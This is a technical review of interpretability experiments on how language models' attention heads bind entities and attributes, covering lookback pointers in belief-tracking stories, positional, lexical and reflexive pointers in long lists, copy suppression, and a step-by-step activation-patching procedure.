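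Yang and colleagues also tried letter strings, in which the last letter moves forward or the first moves back in the alphabet, and word pairs that are synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-3.1 70B, the stages occurred in the same order in all these tasks, but often involved different heads. The heads' symbol abstraction scores on the triples correlated at 0.20 with their scores on letter strings and 0.08 with their scores on word pairs. Within the word-pair task, symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63. The group names therefore describe a head's role in a particular task more than a fixed kind of head.

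Letter-string tasks also require more than copying, since the answer may not appear in the unfinished example. The MLPs that affected the answer were mostly in layers after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model fetches a letter first and then changes it.

### What makes the heads arise in training

Li and Webb asked whether these mechanisms come from the transformer's design or from its training data. They trained models from scratch on five-token prompts, each containing one complete triple and the first two tokens of the next. For example, a model should complete A1 B1 A1 A2 B2 with A2.

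The transformer learned only part of the circuit. Three heads in an early layer met the criteria for symbol abstraction heads because they attended from the third token to its match, and patching them between the rules affected the answer. But Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the model kept the two candidate answers in separate subspaces at the last token and gradually rotated them, depending on the rule, until the right one lay where the output layer could read it. Li and Webb suspect that a model needs more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the other two groups.

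To compare many models, they used an edit in place of a search for heads. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts, then replaced one average with the other in new prompts:

$$z \leftarrow z - \bar z_{ABA} + \bar z_{ABB}$$

They applied the edit at every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer for the opposite rule. The averages come from prompts with many different tokens, and the test prompts use new tokens, so a high flip rate is good evidence that the model uses a signal that doesn't depend on the particular token.

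| What varied | Least diverse setting | Flip rate | More diverse setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever play one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The zero in the first row means little, because models trained on 200 prompts never learned to solve new ones. The last row is more informative. If a token appears only as A during training, a model can learn this and ignore the relation between the first and third tokens. The models in this test solved ordinary new prompts almost perfectly at every setting, but those with a small vocabulary and strongly tied roles failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

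Li and Webb measured these flip rates when a model first became accurate. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that, so low diversity delays the signal without necessarily preventing it. A much smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, did not show this delay. On the 50-token vocabulary, its flip rate was 96% as soon as it was accurate, compared with 0% for the model the size of GPT-2 small. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also found that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

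Changes to the architecture mattered much less. The flip rate was 100% when Li and Webb gave each token position its own MLP weights, 100% when they forced queries, keys and values to share one matrix, and about 90% when they replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. A network made only of MLPs, with no attention heads, also reached 100% in all five runs. A high flip rate therefore shows that the activations contain a token-independent signal, but not that an attention head transmits it.

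### Two pairs and a question

Li and Webb's binding task has the same form as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which a model should complete with "tall", but uses arbitrary tokens. They averaged the residual stream at the final token separately for prompts that query the first pair and prompts that query the second. Replacing the first average with the second should make the model answer as if the prompt queried the second pair. They estimated the averages with half of the entities and tested the edit on the other half.

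The edit changed every answer to the other entity's attribute, in both the transformer and the MLP-only network. Training on tokens that appeared only as entities or only as attributes lowered the transformer's flip rate to 44%, and a vocabulary of five tokens lowered it to 23%. The averages contain no information about the held-out entities, so the signal doesn't depend on which entity the question names.

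Patching individual heads in the transformer provides evidence that is unavailable from the edit. The two prompts ask about Alice and should end with "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one and second in the other.

| Prompt | Order of the tokens | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Alice friendly Bob tall Alice | friendly |
| Patched run | Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly |

If a head at the final "Alice" sends the name or the attribute, copying its output from the donor changes nothing. If it sends "first pair", the model should answer "tall", because Bob's pair comes first in the second prompt. Copying the outputs of heads 0.3 and 0.6 had this effect. Their outputs were also similar across prompts where the queried pair was in the same place in the list, whatever the tokens were. The heads that fetch the attribute were spread over later layers, and head 5.7 had the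 strongest effect.

The result ties a position signal to particular heads, unlike the edits to Llama 2 7B's residual stream. Heads 0.3 and 0.6 are in the first layer, so all they can read from Alice's earlier mention is her name and its absolute index. The same is true of head 0.1 in GPT-2 small.

Order in the list, absolute index, and distance could each explain the whole binding result, because the first entity is always the first token, the second entity is always the third, and the question is always the fifth. Adding a varying number of filler tokens would help separate these explanations. Testing for an ID that works independently of order would require something like Feng and Steinhardt's double swap of IDs.

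## Retrieval by pointer in larger models, and where position fails

In Li and Webb's small transformer, two heads send a pair's position in the list to the question token, and later heads use that position to fetch the attribute. Much larger models seem to split retrieval into similar steps. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what story characters believe, and they called the pattern they found a lookback.

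In a lookback, the model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model uses the payload. The pointer contributes to a head's query and the address to a key, so the head attends to the token that holds the address and brings back the payload. The pointer and address need not be identical vectors, as long as the head's QK circuit gives the pair a high score.

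Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training would favour this arrangement. The model processes the story before the question, and storing labelled information at a few tokens means it doesn't have to compute the answer to every possible question in advance.

### One story, two lookups

In a shortened version of the stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither character sees what the other does. If asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". If asked what she believes the bottle contains, it should answer "unknown".

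Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID that marks it as the first or second of its kind. The model then copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which has its own ID as the second drink. When the question arrives, the IDs of Carla and the cup also reach the final token, and the model then does two lookups.

| Lookup | Pointer at the final token | Address at "coffee" | Payload |
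|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | second character, second object | second character, second object | the ID "second drink" |
| Answer lookback | second drink | second drink | the word "coffee" |

On this account, the final token attends to "coffee" twice. In the binding lookback, heads retrieve a label that would be the same if Carla had poured tea, and in the answer lookback, heads retrieve the word itself. Heads from the two steps could have nearly identical attention patterns and still pass on different information.

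### An answer that fits neither story

To test this, the researchers patched the residual stream at the final token, the colon after "Answer", with activations from a donor story. The donor story has the same question but reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks.

| Story | First sentence | Second sentence | Answer for Carla and the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, coffee | coffee |
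| Donor | Carla, cup, tea | Bob, bottle, another new drink | tea |

If the patched activation contains the donor's answer as a word, the model should output "tea". If it contains the names from the question, "Carla" and "cup", the output should stay "coffee", because those names are linked to coffee in the original story. If it contains a reference to the first drink, the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer".

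"Beer" is the informative outcome for the same reason as "cross" in the seven-box task. It is wrong for both stories and doesn't appear in the donor, so to produce it the model has to combine a location from one story with a word from the other. A patch that only damaged the computation would be unlikely to produce "beer" consistently.

Patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer". Patching after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The final token therefore holds a pointer for about 20 layers and the answer only afterwards, which places the answer lookback between layers 52 and 56. The results were the same when the researchers patched only a small subspace of the activation, selected with the Desiderata-based Component Masking method from the box study.

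The test leaves some ambiguity about what the pointer contains. In these stories, the first character always fills the first object with the first drink, so a pointer to "first character, first object" would also lead to "beer". The case for a separate drink ID depends partly on timing, because the model seems to use the character and object IDs earlier.

The test also can't separate order from token index, since the two stories have the same layout. But when the researchers patched between unrelated stories from BigToM, an existing set of belief questions, they again found a pointer at layers 33 to 51. A token index from one story would rarely match the right word in an unrelated one, so the pointer more likely encodes order. However, the directions that held the pointer in BigToM differed considerably from those in the simpler stories, which suggests that the model doesn't have a single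 format for it.

### Where the addresses are

The addresses should be at the drink tokens. To look for them, Prakash and colleagues used a donor prompt with the same words but with the two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's activations at the same words. This changed whether the model had read each drink in the first sentence or the second, but kept the drink itself the same.

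If "coffee" stored the name "Carla", this exchange would have no effect, because Carla has the coffee in both versions. If "coffee" stored ordering IDs, the question's pointer to the second character and object would now match "beer". The answer changed to "beer", most reliably when the researchers patched layers 33 to 38. In the earliest layers, the activation at each drink mainly encodes the word, so the exchange doesn't change the answer.

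The researchers also traced the IDs back to the names and objects. When they swapped the IDs at these tokens while holding the activations at the drinks fixed, the answer switched to the other drink. When those activations could update, the swap had little effect. The lookback account predicts both results. If the activations at the drinks are fixed, only the pointer changes, so it matches the wrong address. If they can update, the pointer and address change together and still match.

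| Tokens patched | Information they seem to hold | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects in the story | their own ordering IDs | 20–34 |
| Drinks | IDs of the character, the object and the drink | 33–38 |
| Final token | ID of the right drink | 34–52 |
| Final token | the drink as a word | from 56 |

All the results come from cases that the model answers correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets about 95% of these stories right, but many smaller models do much worse, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 35%. The researchers found the same stages when they repeated the experiments in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which also do well on the task. In Qwen, the stages also appeared in stories with three characters, objects and drinks. A model that fails the task may lack one of the stages, or it may have all of them but in a less reliable form. The experiments don't distinguish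 between the two.

### When one character can see the other

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should then know what is in the cup, even though he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback. In their account, the sentence about who can see whom gets its own ID, and later tokens use a copy of that ID to retrieve information about the observed character.

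Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer only at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. At the layers in between, the researchers had to patch both to change the answer. A lookback should produce this pattern, because changing only one copy of a reference creates a mismatch. The researchers suspect that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, but stories with two characters were not enough to establish this.

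### Which heads carry the pointer

In the lookback study, Prakash and colleagues patch whole activations at tokens, so their interventions don't identify which heads are responsible. In an appendix, they measure how strongly each head's query weights overlap with the subspace that holds the pointer, and how strongly its value weights overlap with the subspace that holds the answer. Both overlaps are strongest in later layers, which fits the account, but a head that can read a subspace doesn't necessarily use it. Their claim that the final token attends to the drink twice is also an inference, based on which tokens hold which information at which layers.

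The best evidence of this kind for individual heads comes from a vision-language model. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" Each patching experiment used two runs with different pictures and questions, chosen so that each kind of information a patch might carry led to a different letter.

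Sixteen "binding heads" act at the word "star" in the question and locate the panel with the star. Patching in these heads' outputs from the donor made the model read the letter at the donor's panel location in its own picture in 85.9% of cases. Another 16 heads, called "relay heads", act at the final colon and collect the location from the question. "Gaze heads" then use the location to attend to the panel and fetch the letter.

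The relay heads attend to the word "star" but mainly pass on where the star is, although an attention plot would suggest that they copy the word. Replacing only the values they read at "star" moved the answer to the donor's location in 47.3% of cases. The same replacement at the question mark after it did so in 9.9%, and no other token exceeded 0.2%. In a stricter test, the researchers patched the binding heads in one run, then let the relay heads in an untouched run read the patched run's activation at "star". Nothing else passed between the runs, and the answer still moved in 89.0% of cases.

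"Position" here means a place in a picture, and the main experiments use one artificial task, so the result doesn't show that Llama-3-70B-Instruct has matching heads. In text models, the most similar heads are the position transmitters in the seven-box circuit. Tang and colleagues call the signal from the corresponding heads in their circuits an order ID. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) also reports a group of heads that route pointers or addresses in two Gemma models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the result did not hold in a 3-billion-parameter one.

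### Three ways to find a word

The belief stories have two or three items of each kind. A positional pointer such as "second" should work well with so few items but might not with twenty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer lists and found that models combine three kinds of pointer.

Take a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. If the question is what Tim loves, the final token could carry:

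- a *positional* pointer, "fourth", which leads to whatever is fourth in the list
- a *lexical* pointer, "Tim", which leads to the word that the model bound to Tim
- a *reflexive* pointer to "tea" itself, which the model picked up earlier and now uses to find "tea" in the list

The use of the reflexive pointer is clearer for the question "Who loves tea?" than for a question whose answer is "tea", where the pointer seems redundant because a model that has it might as well answer "tea". A language model reads from left to right and "Tim" comes before "tea", so it can't store "tea" at "Tim". A lexical pointer to "tea" would therefore find no matching address there. The model can instead store a reference to "Tim" at "tea", retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and use it to find "Tim".

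In the seven-box test, the donor's objects did not appear in the original list, and in the belief stories, the donor's drinks were also new. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed donors whose words appear in the original, so that each pointer leads to a different word there. In their example, the donor's list is Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, and Tim and tea, and its question is what Ann loves.

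| Pointer at the donor's final token | What it refers to | Answer after patching into the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second place | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |
| None has an effect | – | tea |

They patched the whole residual stream at the final token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The nine models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two of the ten tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten. The subjects ranged from drinks at a restaurant to instruments at a music festival, and most tasks linked three items in each group instead of two.

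### The middle of a long list

In a list of 20 groups, the positional pointer almost completely controlled the answer when it referred to the first or last group. When it referred to a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. The same U-shaped pattern appeared in the other models.

Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions. They clustered around the place the positional pointer indicated and became less common further away. A pointer to the eighth group, for example, might produce an answer from the seventh or ninth. The model therefore still has information about position in the middle of the list, but it is too imprecise to select one item.

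The activations show a similar loss of precision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to identify a group's place from the activations. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. Because longer lists also have more tokens, the researchers padded shorter lists with filler until every prompt was as long as a 20-group prompt. The results hardly changed, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

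The lexical and reflexive pointers compensate where the positional pointer fails, and how much each contributes depends on where the answer sits in its group. The reflexive pointer contributes most when the answer comes first, as with "Who loves tea?", and the lexical pointer contributes most when it comes last. In groups of three, the model uses both for a question about the middle item. Both are much sharper than the positional pointer because each raises the score of a single item.

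The three signals interact, so their effects don't simply add up. When the lexical pointer refers to a group near the one the positional pointer indicates, the lexical effect grows and the positional effect shrinks. When the lexical pointer refers to a group near the one the reflexive pointer indicates, the reflexive pointer suppresses it. If all the pointers relevant to a question agree, as they do in ordinary text, the model reliably answers with the item they indicate.

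This helps explain why earlier experiments found such a clean positional signal. A reflexive pointer to "tea" can't retrieve anything from a story that doesn't mention tea. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the lexical or reflexive pointers referred to, the models relied on position instead, which was again imprecise in the middle of the list. The lists in the earlier experiments were also short, and a two-item list has no middle positions where this imprecision could appear.

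### Is the reflexive pointer just the answer?

In the Ann and Joe example, the donor's answer is "pie" and the reflexive pointer also predicts "pie", so the patch might simply carry the donor's answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by giving the donor an answer that appears nowhere in the original, such as "cod". If the patched activation contained the answer, the model should output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would match no word in the original list.

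In Gemma 2 2B, patching the usual layer did not produce the donor's new word, but patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, did. The failure at the usual layer was therefore not caused by the model suppressing answers that aren't in the text. Blocking attention to the target word stopped the model from giving the reflexive answer if the patch came before retrieval, but not if it came afterwards. The signal in the earlier layer is therefore a reference that the model still has to look up.

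### A formula for the mixture

To test how well three pointers explain the answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. The curve's width $\sigma$ varies with the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of exactly one group, by an amount that depends on where that group is.

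For each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices in a 20-group list, the researchers ran 150 patching experiments and averaged the probabilities the model gave the items. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and set aside the rest for validation and testing. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a score that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, with columns for the answer's place in its three-item group.

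| Formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with position as a single exact place | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell-curve position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
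| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the assumption that the model retrieves the item at one exact place. That assumption scores slightly below giving every group the same probability, because it puts all the probability on an item the model often doesn't choose. A blurred position signal alone scores much higher, from 0.69 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5 7B on the same task, it scores 0.86 for answers in first place, against 0.94 for the full formula. Position is therefore still an important part of the mixture, and it fails mostly because it is imprecise.

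The 95% agreement is between average distributions, which smooth out differences between prompts with the same three indices, so it doesn't show that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also has 44 adjustable parameters for a 20-item list, and the held-out combinations use places that also appeared in the fitting data. It is a compact description of how the pointers combine, but the researchers fitted new weights for each model and task.

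A formula of this kind doesn't show whether separate heads handle the different pointers. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found that a single head can use at least two of them. They studied nine heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that attend to the right box in a list of nine objects and boxes. To isolate the directions responsible for the match in each head, they compared the queries and keys for boxes that match the question in some respect with those for boxes that don't.

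Matching by order used two or three dimensions of a head's query and key space, and matching by the queried word used nine or ten. When Lee and colleagues swapped two boxes' keys along either set of directions, some of the attention moved to the other box, and when they swapped both sets, most of it moved. These experiments test how a head chooses where to attend. They don't show that it sends an order signal onward, because it may copy the box's label in every case.

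### Longer and more natural text

Because lists of short sentences are unlike most text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time and 10,000 in total. In Gemma 2 2B on a task with objects and boxes, the mixture changed little at first, even when the text became ten times longer.

With more filler, the lexical pointer weakened, and positional and near-miss answers became somewhat more common. The positional signal became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but was stronger in the second half. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents. The test tracked how often each pointer determined the answer, so it is better evidence for the three-pointer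 account than for the particular fitted weights.

The results also held when each group's wording was chosen at random from 12 variants. However, the filler contained nothing the model needed to track, whereas in real documents the same people come up repeatedly and facts about them change.

### Models that encode position differently

All nine of these models apply rotary encodings in every layer. Some newer models vary the encoding between layers or leave it out of some. A common design alternates local layers, where each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, with global layers, where it can attend to the whole text. Only the local layers use rotary encodings.

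In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of patching experiment on 22 models and 29 tasks, with 20 groups in each list. The positional pointer had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that use the same rotary encoding throughout. In all nine models with mixed designs, the lexical or reflexive pointer had the largest share. The gap between the closest models in the two sets is small, though. Among answers that fit one of the three pointers, position accounted for about 37% in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses the same encoding throughout, and 35% in Command R7B, which has a mixed design.

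These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that another team had trained alike except for the attention design. Restricting half the layers to a local window did not reduce the share of positional answers. Also removing rotary encodings from the global layers cut that share from 17.6% to 10.0%. The lexical pointer was the largest of the three pointers in every model, so this experiment reproduces the direction of the shift but not the change in which pointer dominates.

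The positional share probably fell because layers that attend to the whole text build less reliable ordering IDs without position encodings. A linear probe recovered an item's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy in the version with rotary encodings everywhere, but only 82.7% in the version without them in the global layers. Its accuracy for the object paired with each box stayed near 99% in both versions.

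The shift hurts performance on some tasks and helps on others. When the model had to choose among four keys that shared two of their four words, the version with rotary encodings everywhere scored 84.6% and the mixed version scored 57.4%. When it had to return every value stored under a key, the mixed version scored 80.8% and the fully rotary version scored 35.0%. A model that finds items by their content does well when it must return every match, but is more likely to confuse items with similar names.

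### Do these pointers carry content?

Enouen and Galhotra group the lexical and reflexive pointers as "semantic" because both depend on particular words, but the two differ in what an attention head sends.

The lexical pointer is mostly an ordinary token signal, because each head passes on the word it attends to. If the question asks what Tim loves, a head at the final token can attend to "Tim" and copy it. Another head then uses that name to find "tea" and copies "tea". The name stored at "tea" affects where the second head attends, through its key, but that head doesn't need to pass on the name.

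The reflexive pointer works differently. Suppose a list says the ball is in Box Q, and the question asks what Box Q contains. The "Q" in the list stores a reference to "ball". A head at the question's "Q" attends to the earlier "Q" and collects this reference. A head at the final token then attends to the question's "Q" and collects the reference from there.

Attention-blocking experiments in Gemma 2 2B support this route. In layers 8 to 12, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the question's box label from attending to its earlier mention and the token just after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the question named the object and asked for its box, they blocked the object's attention to every object and box in the list, and accuracy stayed at 90%. In that case, the lexical pointer requires only the word already in the question.

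When the researchers moved the reflexive pointer from one list to another, it led to the same word at a different position. An ordering ID would have led to a different word, so the pointer must contain something specific to the original word. The pointer is non-content only in that it doesn't describe the token the head attends to. It still carries information about another token's identity, although the model can't output that information directly.

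This could matter for the position transmitters in Llama-7B, which attend to a box's letter in a question of this form. The test that found their position signal used donor objects that were absent from the original list. A reflexive pointer to one of those objects would have had no match in that list, so the test would have missed such pointers even if the same heads were also sending them.

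## How to test what a head transmits

Researchers often name a head after its attention pattern, as with "previous-token", "duplicate-token" and "induction" heads. They usually assign these names using a score computed on meaningless text.

### Scores for attention patterns

The text is a run of $N$ random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head can find its target in the copy only through repetition or position. For each position $i$ in the copy, the experimenter takes the head's attention $a_{i,t(i)}$ to one target $t(i)$ and averages:

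$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} a_{i,\,t(i)}$$

The target depends on the score. The last column shows where a head with a perfect score would attend from the second B in the text A B C D E A B C D E.

| Score | Target $t(i)$ | From the second B |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $i-1$ | second A |
| Duplicate-token | $i-N$ | first B |
| Induction | $i-N+1$ | first C |

Wang and colleagues used 100 tokens, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used 1,000 common ones. The 2026 study leaves the last token out of the induction score because nothing follows it in the first copy.

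The names also vary. The "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern. Classifying by the usual induction target gives the same label for 86.9% of its heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) calls the same pattern "anti-induction". Other researchers use that word for heads that lower the score of the token that followed the earlier copy, which is an effect on the output rather than an attention pattern.

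The choice of cut-off also affects which heads receive a class. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) assigns a class only if a head's attention to the target is at least 30 times what uniform attention would give. This requires a weight of about 0.3 in a 100-token text but only 0.03 in a 1,000-token one.

A score on random tokens can also miss a head. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small doesn't stand out on the duplicate-token test. Wang and colleagues found that in ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention.

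None of these scores involves the head's OV matrix, so replacing that matrix with random numbers would leave the head's score the same. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 both attend from the second "John" to the first, but 0.1 can add little except an index, while 3.0 seems mainly to mark the name as a repeat. A head also collects information from tokens its label doesn't mention. In the model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines, even head 1.1, which shows the previous-token behaviour, puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

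### Copy scores

A copy score tests whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 definition requires an induction head to attend to the right token and copy it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both criteria to every head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To score copying, it measures how much each head's output raises the attended token's logit compared with 512 random tokens that don't appear in the text. It counts a head as an induction head only if the head scores above the 95th percentile on both attention and copying.

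*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies induction heads by their attention pattern alone, without the second criterion, copying. It cites a pruning study in which total copying capacity fell almost linearly, starting with the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some degree. This is a fair reason not to use copying to identify induction heads, but copying is still worth measuring to find out what a head sends.

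Heads can also copy in different ways, which an induction score alone can't distinguish. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) repeats a sequence of random tokens with a multi-token word at the end of each copy. By intervening on heads, it separates those that make the next random token more likely from those that make a later part of the word more likely. The second kind seems to copy the whole word or its meaning.

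A high copy score doesn't show what a head does in a particular task. In GPT-2 small, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 copy tokens in random text but serve as pointers in the Mary and John sentence.

### Four readings of the S-inhibition heads

The common measurements give quite different impressions of the four S-inhibition heads.

| Measurement | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the final "to" | Average of 0.51 on the second "John" | What the heads read there |
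| Copy score | Wang and colleagues report none | Anything written at "John" after the first MLP |
| Direct effect on the logits | Not among the few large effects | Effects that pass through later heads |
| Effect through the name movers' queries | Patching any of the four lowers the logit difference | Whether the heads send a name or a location |

The attention weight suggests that the heads copy "John". A copy score would test that idea but could not detect the alternative, because Wang and colleagues compute it from the residual stream just after the first MLP, before heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 have written anything at the second "John". A high score would show that the heads can copy names, but a low score would not show what they send instead.

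Judged by their direct effect, the heads look almost irrelevant, because only heads in the last layers have large direct effects. However, after Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, the S-inhibition heads were among those that directly raised the logit difference. The last measurement detects the heads because it traces their output to the heads that use it. Separating the location from the name still required the experiment with six donor sentences.

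Other measurements can undervalue heads that write signals for later use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their behaviour depends on context, beyond what the token types predict. The name movers rank high, while duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, which supply the signal, rank near last. Duplicate-token heads rank low because they apply the same simple rule everywhere, which makes their behaviour easy to predict, even though the circuit depends on them.

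### A head that sends the word with its sign reversed

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, by contrast, sends a word's content, which lowers that word's score. In the Mary and John sentence, it attends to "Mary", as the name movers do. Wang and colleagues computed a copy score with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. The two negative name movers, including 10.7, scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

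McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. In their example, the prompt is "All's fair in love and", and earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers the prediction of that word, which leaves more probability for "war".

They tested the head's OV and QK circuits using its weights. For the OV circuit, they assumed the head attended to a single token and computed the effect on every logit. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a predicted token's output direction as the query. In 95.72% of cases, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token. The head therefore attends to the word that the model is about to repeat.

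Weights show what a head could do, so McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of its real behaviour this account covers. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own score, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted. They replaced everything else with averages. With $D$ as the average KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's predictions move), the share of the head's effect that survives is

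$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept parts only}}}{D_{\text{head averaged out}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only the head's output to "less of this word" preserves 81.1% of its direct effect, which leaves a little under a fifth for anything else, such as a position signal. For the S-inhibition heads, by contrast, position accounts for about 70% of the swing in the six-donor experiment.

Head 10.7 and the S-inhibition heads both make a name less likely, so the model's answer alone can't distinguish them. Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss goes directly to the logits, while the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where later heads attend.

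Copy suppression also distorts experiments that remove heads. When an experimenter removes the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the answer changes less than it otherwise would. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in the names task to copy suppression.

### A procedure

If a head attends mostly to one token and patching the head's output changes the answer, five experiments help establish what it transmits when run in order.

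The first holds the attention pattern fixed and replaces only the values:

$$\tilde h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{original}}\; W_{OV}\, x_j^{\text{donor}}$$

Patching a head's output brings in both the donor's attention weights and its values. If the head attended to a different word in the donor, the change in the answer is weak evidence of what it reads from the original word. Replacing only the values avoids this problem, and doing so one token at a time shows which token supplies the signal, as it did for the relay heads in the vision-language model. An attention pattern can itself carry information, so it's worth running the opposite patch too, with the donor's weights and the original values.

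The next experiment uses pairs of inputs that differ in only one property, so that an effect of a word's position isn't credited to the word itself, or the reverse. One donor input changes the word and keeps its position, and another keeps the word and changes its position. Wang and colleagues used such pairs to show that the heads feeding the S-inhibition heads supply the name's position but very little information about which name it is.

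Third, the test should include at least one input for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. A patch that only lowers the correct answer's score may have damaged the computation. If the patch changes nothing, the head may send information that both inputs share, or it may send nothing at all. The seven-box test, with its "cross" answer, avoids both problems.

Similar reasoning could separate three senses of position that a name swap does not distinguish: the absolute index of the first "John", its distance from the second, and its order among the names. Each row of the table describes patching the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a donor sentence into another. The last three columns give the expected answer if the heads send the index, the distance, or the order. All the sentences end with "John gave a drink to".

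| Donor begins | Patched sentence begins | Index | Distance | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the old grey store | When Mary and John went to the store | Mary | John | Mary |
| Then, when John and Mary left home | When Mary and John went to the store | Mary | Mary | John |
| When Mary and John went to the store | Then, when Mary and John went to the store | John | Mary | Mary |

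In the first row, the donor's first "John" is eight tokens before the second. In the patched sentence, "Mary" is eight tokens before the second "John", so a distance signal would make the name movers avoid "Mary" and output "John". In the second row, the donor's "John" has the same index and distance as in the patched sentence but comes first among the names. The third row resembles Wang and colleagues' test with longer openings, which gave evidence against absolute index. The first two rows would help decide between distance and order, which that test left open. However, the second row can't distinguish order from a signal for "the name before 'and'", because both would give the same answer.

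These predictions assume that position outweighs the name, as it did in the six-donor experiment, since every donor also has "John" as the giver.

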